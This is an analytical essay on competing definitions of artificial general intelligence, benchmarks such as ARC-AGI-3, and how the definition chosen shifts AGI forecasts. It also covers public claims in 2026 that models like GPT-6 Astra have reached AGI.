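Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, has a more basic objection to adding up the scores, which is that speed can then make up for memory. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because the total isn't limited by the weakest one.

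An alternative to averaging the ten scores is to take their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, which is zero if any score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) does this with the published scores. GPT-5's scores for the four parts of working memory are 100, 0, 25 and 50, which average 43.8. Their geometric mean comes out at 1.9 rather than zero, apparently because the calculation replaces the 0 with something close to 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give 18.8, so this method also depends on an arbitrary choice.

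*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the marks to sensing and movement. A model with no body and perfect scores in everything else would get 50%. The score therefore depends on how much a body is assumed to matter to intelligence, and nothing in the formula justifies the weight chosen.

### Jaggedness

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's *jagged*. It had full marks in mathematics and none for remembering things from the day before, a combination rarely seen in a healthy person. Performance is also uneven within a single subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. It cites a field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on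 others that seemed similar.

This makes an average hard to interpret. Two models could both answer 90% of questions correctly, but one might fail only on an obscure topic that its users can avoid, while the other fails at random. The second would be much less useful, but the average would not show this.

It also makes people doubt that AGI has a threshold. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote that "there is no clear finish line", because abilities don't all arrive together. They preferred to watch for specific dangerous capabilities, such as designing viruses. Seven months later, Hendrycks and Schmidt were among those who set the threshold for AGI at a score of 100%. The two positions are compatible if the score is mainly for finding weaknesses, but not if governments are supposed to act when a model reaches 100%.

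### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in 2019 that all scores of this type measure the wrong thing. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises him, benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can raise by adding enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from old ones. On this view, someone who becomes a decent chess player after ten games shows more intelligence than a program that plays better after ten million.

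The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turned this into a definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation's tests use puzzles that need almost no outside knowledge. In the first two versions, a solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one into the other. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win.

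Before the release, about 500 members of the public played the games. People could solve every game. A model's score depends on how the number of actions it uses on each level compares with the number used by the median player who completed that level. According to the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI model scored about half of one per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, by the foundation's measurement, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

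### Why Astra has two scores

The two numbers come from different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes a model each new screen, sends back its moves and controls what the model can keep from earlier turns. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model can keep notes between turns, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve that reasoning and condense the record when it gets too long.

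OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, couldn't get past the first level with the official harness but solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning.

For Astra, the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Its Standard scores are also hard to explain, since it scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" but 17.5% at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a popular comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which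 is still a very large improvement.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For ARC-AGI-3, where the harness mostly lets the model retain its earlier reasoning, the higher score seems a reasonable measure of the product, but it is much less useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

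ARC Prize wrongly expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels. On other measures of efficiency, Astra is far behind people. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. Counting actions within a game also leaves out training. A model trained on thousands of similar games would need few actions in a new one, and that would be the bought skill Chollet warned about.

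### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most exact definition of machine intelligence has no human beings in it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

π is the *agent*, the system being tested, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An *environment*, μ, is anything the agent can act in and get rewards from, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so one that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in E.

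Under the formula, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across all possible tasks, with simple tasks counting most. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the formula to argue that intelligence is a continuum with a theoretical upper end. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score.

Nobody can calculate the score, even in principle. The main difficulty is K(μ), since the sum's infinitely many terms alone wouldn't rule out a good approximation. To show that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. If you ran them all, some would still be running after a year, and you would need to know whether they will eventually produce the environment or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. You can lower your estimate of K by finding a shorter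 program, but you generally can't know that it is the shortest. AIXI is uncomputable too, so no one can build the agent that would get the top score.

Genewein and colleagues mention another objection, that average performance over all computable worlds may not matter much in ours. Restricting E to tasks people care about would answer this objection, but would bring back the disputes over lists and weights that the formula avoids. The formula could rank two systems if anyone could compute it, but it doesn't set a score at which AGI begins.

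### One model, every definition

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good model for comparing all these definitions because many people have tested it.

| Definition or test | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 physics test | Cannot be judged | It has learned modern physics |
| Turing test | Cannot be judged | The trials described earlier used older models, several of which passed |
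| Ng's Turing-AGI test | Cannot be judged | No published trial |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Fails | It has no body |
| OpenAI's Charter | Cannot be judged | No measurement of its share of paid work |
| Feng and colleagues, Level 1 | Passes | The models of 2024 already did |
| Levels of AGI, "emerging" | Passes | Weaker models already did |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Fails | Genewein and colleagues' judgement of current models |
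| DeepMind's ten faculties | Cannot be judged | Burnell and colleagues report missing tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100 points | Probably fails | No published score, but current models still learn poorly after training |
| ARC Prize's definition | Fails | 62.7% in the Standard harness |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Cannot be judged | Nobody can compute it |

Astra passes only the two standards that its predecessors had already met. The failures are less secure than they look.

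The verdict on "competent AGI" is an expert opinion. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", in a text recent enough to cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They don't list the tasks they have in mind or count how many the models can do. Astra would surely beat the median adult on most written exam questions, but it might not on most tasks from an ordinary working week, which can depend on half-remembered conversations and involve new colleagues.

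ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a person can learn, and a few hundred levels of small, tidy games can't show that a system meets it. The foundation said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it now says of Astra that it is "not claiming that it is AGI." The Standard harness result strengthens the case that Astra doesn't meet the definition, because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

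The evidence that Astra meets the Charter definition is weaker than the publicity suggests. OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering, science and professional work, and reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But "state of the art" means better than other models, while the Charter definition requires a comparison with the people who do the work. The FrontierMath score is also limited to mathematics, and mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy.

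Hendrycks and colleagues' score would be the easiest missing result to obtain, because they wrote their tasks so that anyone can grade a model by hand. If Astra still got zero for storing memories, it could score at most 90 points. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the clear weaknesses of today's models, so Astra is very unlikely to get full marks for storing memories. A grader would first have to decide whether to count notes that a product saves on its users and looks up later. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes as part of the system, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call them another contortion.

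## How does the choice of definition move forecasts?

A forecast date for AGI depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve and on what they will accept as AGI. Suppose two people agree that software will do nearly all office work by 2032 and that robots will be able to wire a house by 2050. If one counts the office software as AGI and the other also requires manual work such as wiring, their AGI dates will be 18 years apart.

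Forecasters rarely have the same expectations about the future, so a gap between their forecasts can reflect those expectations as well as their definitions of AGI. The easiest way to isolate the effect of a definition is to find cases where roughly the same people made forecasts under different definitions.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. One of its best-known questions concerns the first "weakly general AI system". An earlier wording, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gave four criteria for the same target and called any system that met them "an artificial general intelligence". Anyone who quotes an old median from this question as a date for AGI is therefore quoting a date for what Metaculus now calls a weakly general system.

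A companion question about the first "general AI system" has harder criteria, which include a Turing test and three other requirements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that copies the question, details the Turing test, and *In what year will we have AGI* lists the other three requirements.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Good enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Two hours long, with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
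| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% on each subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the APPS programming problems at the first attempt |
| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car from the instructions people get |
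| Median forecast, July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both definitions require a single system to meet all the criteria, so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. A typical college-educated person should find all the weaker definition's criteria easy, while the harder definition's criteria only have to be achievable by some people.

The harder criteria add about four years. About 1,800 people had forecast the weaker question and 1,900 the harder one. Because they were volunteers, the two groups overlap but aren't identical, though this is still one of the cleaner comparisons available. Much of the delay probably comes from the model car requirement. In October 2025, a list of related forecasts beside Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) gave a median of May 2029 for a long adversarial Turing test alone, more than three years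 before the median for all four criteria together.

In July 2025, the median forecast on the weaker Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 2 May 2027, about 22 months away. A year later the median was 25 months away, even though AI systems had improved a great deal. The question's criteria probably explain this. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. With the Loebner Prize gone, someone would also have to organise an equivalent contest. The SAT criterion limits how many SAT exams can be in a model's training data, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten. Forecasters therefore have to predict when somebody will run and certify the tests, as well as when a machine could pass them.

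In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says the forecasting question's criteria for general AI are both too strict and too lax. A system that could do remote jobs or help with research might fail for lack of robotic skill, while one that passed might still be unable to do most remote jobs. The criteria don't require any new scientific ideas, so the question's median forecast of 2032 is no guide to when a system might pass the 1911 test.

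### Every task and every occupation

A much larger gap appears in the surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were asked to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

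Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

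These gaps are strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, machines should be able to do every occupation first, because a machine might do every existing job and still fail at some task that nobody does for a living.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest several. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. People who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation", or thought the question was about adoption despite the instructions.

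Other answers in the survey count against physical work as the main explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If respondents had mainly doubted robots' physical abilities, more of them would presumably have named manual jobs such as plumbing. AI researchers may find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job, even when they accept in the abstract that it could do every task.

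The method of combining answers probably exaggerates the gap. Each person gave three points, such as the probability of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. For people who answered in this format, anything after 2073 depends on how the fitted curve continues, and 2116 is well beyond that. The earlier part of the forecast is less sensitive to wording, with the combined probability reaching 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

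The format of the question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents were given years and estimated probabilities, while the other half were given probabilities and estimated years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the published forecast of 2047 combines the two equally.

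One remedy is to report a range instead of a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers on tasks and occupations and suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is less memorable than "2047", but it gives a better idea of what the researchers believe.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison uses human performance in 2025,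 so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools.

The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Panelists estimated the chance of this before giving a date, and the median estimate was 80% in both groups.

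The panel's dates assume that AGI will happen, and leaving out that condition makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks. An expert who held both median views would give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Her overall probability for 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For it to reach 50%, the conditional probability would have to reach 62.5%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% at about 2057.

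The panel also forecast a future vote, which is slightly different from forecasting AGI itself. A system might meet the definition several years before most panelists agreed that it did. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute had to revise an earlier report over a similar confusion between what panelists would say and what would happen. A footnote in the 2026 article describes AGI as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a harder standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

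In most respects, the panel's definition is still easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task". It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and lets the machine cost more than a person. It is stricter in requiring a commercial product and a comparison with very good professionals. Yet the experts' date is eight years later than the researchers' date of 2042 for every task, even though the researchers answered more than a year earlier, before much of the recent progress. The definitions can't easily explain why the experts gave a later date, so the difference must come mostly from who answered and how the question was asked.

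### Hassabis's dates

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that even individual forecasters often use different definitions of AGI at different times. Demis Hassabis is a useful case because he has repeated both his definition and his dates in public.

In January 2025, Hassabis told Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 to 2030. In March he told reporters in London that the missing capabilities would start to appear over the next five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In July he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In Davos in January 2026, he again put the chance at 50% by the end of the decade.

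His definition did not change, but the relativity example he used to illustrate it became more specific over the year. This made his standard more explicit without obviously raising it.

As with the AI Impacts respondents, some of the apparent change in his estimate comes from the form of his answers. His range seems to move two to five years later between January and March 2025, but he didn't attach a probability to either range. A 50% chance by 2030 fits both, because 2030 is the end of the first range and the beginning of the second.

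Hassabis and the median expert on the Institute's panel clearly disagree about more than the definition of AGI. His definition is much harder to meet than the panel's, which covers only ordinary professional work, so he should give the later date if both expect the same rate of progress. Instead, his date is about twenty years earlier. He must either expect much faster progress than the panel does or think that an AI that does good office work would need little further improvement to match Einstein.

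### Doubling the length of tasks

One popular way to forecast AGI without defining it is to extrapolate a measured trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The following calculation only illustrates how such a trend extends.

Suppose a model can complete 16-hour tasks and this length doubles every four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long. Getting there takes log₂(125), or about 7.0 doublings:

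4 × log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 28 months.

Four working years, the span from 1911 to 1915, come to 8,000 hours. That is only two doublings beyond one working year, so the total time to reach it is about 36 months. If the count starts in May 2026, the model reaches a year's work in September 2028 and four years' work in May 2029.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed doubling time and the required success rate. With a doubling time of seven months instead of four, the two periods become 49 and 63 months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed tasks 3 hours and 6 minutes long with 80% success. Starting from that length, with the original four-month doubling time, AI would reach tasks equal to a year's work in 37 months and four years' work in 45.

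This calculation does not predict when a system will pass the Einstein test. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The whole calculation therefore lies beyond the range in which anyone has checked the trend, and the trend would have to continue for nine more doublings to reach four years.

Length is also the wrong measure of what Einstein did. For a software task, METR can find skilled people who finish it and record how long they take, but nobody can do that for general relativity. Another 8,000 hours might not have been enough for Einstein's rivals, such as Nordström. The four-year figure comes from one exceptional person, who also worked on other problems and moved from Prague to Zurich to Berlin during that time. A model that could reliably complete four-year engineering projects might still never question the right premise.

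The error could also go the other way. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. A system with the right idea might need very little time to develop it.

### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Some forecasts leave almost no room for arguments about definitions. The Clay Mathematics Institute has published exact statements of its Millennium Prize problems, so there is little doubt about what counts as solving one. Yet in a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%, because they disagreed about the pace of progress. Events soon supported the optimists. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical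 problems of this kind, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three years later.

Different groups can answer the same question very differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of the staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups may picture different discoveries, but that can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points. Another comparison is harder to interpret. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. A programmer and a roofer do different work, so they could give these different answers even if they agreed completely about what AI will be able to do.

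Forecasts of when AI will meet Metaculus' criteria for general AI differ widely, even though the definition is the same. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters who considered these criteria in 2022 gave a median probability of 25% by 2048. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave 50% by 2032. Part of this difference comes from the four years between the forecasts, during which ChatGPT appeared and many people revised their views. Part of it probably comes from Metaculus attracting people with an unusual interest in AI. Manifold's small market on the same criteria had an expected year of 2036, though a few very late forecasts can raise this average.

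These comparisons suggest that the definition might explain a little under a quarter of the 18-year gap between Metaculus' 2032 and the expert panel's 2050. On Metaculus, the forecast for the harder question is about four years later than for the weaker one, and the estimate assumes that switching to the panel's definition would delay Metaculus forecasts by a similar amount. Most of the rest of the gap would then come from different expectations about progress, together with the panel's condition and its unusual question about a future vote. The estimate is a guess, because dropping the model car might bring the date forward, while requiring professional skill in every office job might push it back. Asking both groups both questions would settle how much the definition matters, at very little cost.

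In the AI Impacts surveys, nearly all of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations comes from wording, since the respondents came from the same pool and answered at the same time. This is unusual for a verbal disagreement, because each respondent read an explicit definition and the two definitions describe almost the same event. The respondents don't seem to have had a settled date in mind. Anyone who cites only 2042 or only 2098 is therefore choosing one of two measurements of the same opinion.

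People can share a written definition of AGI and still disagree about whether existing systems meet it. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 3.9% thought one would never exist.

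## Who says AGI has been reached, and by which definition?

Before researchers told Cybernews that AGI already exists, others had made a similar claim. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that the models had many flaws, but expected people to recognise the models decades later as the first true examples of AGI. They compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of calculation. They judge whether a system is AGI by how many kinds of task it can attempt, even if it does many of them quite badly.

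The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, replied within days. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had written, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, and had taken it back within hours. Much of the disagreement disappears under DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which calls a general system "emerging AGI" if it equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing roughly that level, while Marcus was denying a much stronger claim.

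### The claim in *Nature*

A bolder claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, when *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes. It was written by two philosophers, a computer scientist and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as calling the conclusion "straightforward" once people "make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases". They think the fair comparison is with individual people. No person knows everything or is good at everything, so they don't require this of a machine. They count success in the Turing test as part of the evidence.

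Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, so high scores can't establish general intelligence. Capraro summarised the case in three points, reproduced in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026). First, people who say AGI is here have replaced a definition based on robustness, generalisation and reliability with one based on benchmark results. Second, they confuse doing well on benchmarks with coping with novelty. Third, they ignore that completely different processes can produce the same answer.

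Anyone can investigate the first two points by giving a model unfamiliar tasks and counting its failures. The third is Geoffrey Jefferson's complaint about the machine-made sonnet, and no test of behaviour could settle it. Some critics add that people built language models and know they work by predicting text, while nobody designed the human mind. But Chen and colleagues' claim is about what a network has learned to do, and knowing how it learned doesn't tell us that.

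### Jensen Huang's billion-dollar company

In March 2026 Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI would be able to start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Fridman suggested five to twenty years. According to Fortune (2026), Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company wouldn't have to stay valuable, since Fridman had said a billion but not "forever".

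An app that became a craze for one summer might meet this standard. Fortune notes that few researchers accept the standard, because building a successful company may not require the full range of human abilities. R&D World reports that Huang himself put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at 0%. People did build Nvidia, so he was conceding that his agents fall well short of what people can do together.

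On 6 September Huang posted that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. This time he gave no definition. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He obviously does, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make him wrong. The missing definition is a bigger problem because without one nobody can check the claim. Even the March standard hasn't been met in practice. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build a billion-dollar company, but that this is "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, does it.

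Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. The economist Basil Halperin considers share prices a poor signal and would look at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so the 5% or 10% growth that AI executives talk about would raise them noticeably. Real rates barely moved in response to Astra. This is evidence about what investors expect from the economy, but only indirect evidence about Astra, because companies could take years to make use of a real AGI.

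### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Huang's post followed a claim from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing on Astra's release with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Information Age quotes him predicting that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and adding that "it might be about this model". He was predicting what other people will think, so no measurement made in September could have refuted him.

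Altman, who runs the company, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast recorded before Brockman's remarks, and said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

Brockman had pointed to Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's launch post also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who says that Astra effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". But ARC Prize explains that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. According to TNW, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Both statements leave open the possibility that Astra is AGI.

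Other critics did deny it. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was judging Astra by whether it has every human cognitive ability, which is Demis Hassabis's standard. OpenAI's Charter covers only most economically valuable work, which includes little that an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI. She argues that no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. Taken strictly, her argument would also prevent anyone from concluding that Astra is *not* AGI.

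### What would satisfy Marcus?

Marcus was less critical of Astra than of Huang. Physics Forums user gleem passed on his quick reaction in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus labelled it very tentative, but said Astra looked "pretty impressive". He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models, and he felt vindicated because Astra had built them for the games it played, writing down objects and rules in a compact notation. He called how robust this ability is "THE key question". He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best results where a program can check the answer.

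He also wanted to see Astra attempt ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under their published terms, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning.

A commenter in gleem's thread sorts the tasks into three levels of difficulty. Four might be expected of ordinary adults, such as following an unfamiliar film well enough to laugh at the right moments and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two more, including writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, need an expert. The last four, which include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, are at the limits of what anyone can do. A system that did all six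 easier tasks would still need two of the hardest to reach eight.

Roytburg is plainly wrong to present the whole list as what a well-educated adult can do, because some of its criteria are for matching leading humans. Those criteria also make the bet a poor definition of AGI, though the people who wrote it said openly that they had mixed them with criteria for AGI. Marcus has a better standard available in the ten-ability definition he wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 was far from meeting it.

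The consultancy Forrester accused him of shifting the standard from AGI to superintelligence, and declared that AGI had arrived by criteria it had set in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It credits Astra with building tools because Astra wrote small software libraries while playing the ARC games. It gives Astra a bare pass for learning, although what Astra learns is lost when the session ends, and calls collaboration "the thin leg".

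Forrester published its criteria a year in advance, which was good practice. But the first of its four stages, the one it says Astra has reached, only requires a system to work "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. That conflicts with Forrester's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to work "autonomously" and "across domains."

### Superintelligence in November

By late November the argument had moved from AGI to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs, which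 found every step valid.

Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technology on its own. He named no model and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), though he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote more cautiously that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

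Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Musk's claim. He wrote that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he concluded. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints the full post.

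Readers replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. Both are reasonable points about cars, but neither is enough to defend Musk's claim, because superintelligence would have to extend to virtually every field. Alpöge's proof belongs to one field, and a human mathematician worked on it. LeCun's examples would also count against AGI if it has to include physical skills, but they are much weaker evidence if it covers only thinking.

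### Hassabis says two to three years

In Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, no matter how many of Paul Erdős's open mathematical problems they solved (*Fortune*, quoted in ThakiCloud's *AGI Is Still Far Off*). By October he was much more optimistic. He told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI could be two to three years away, in 2028 or 2029, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

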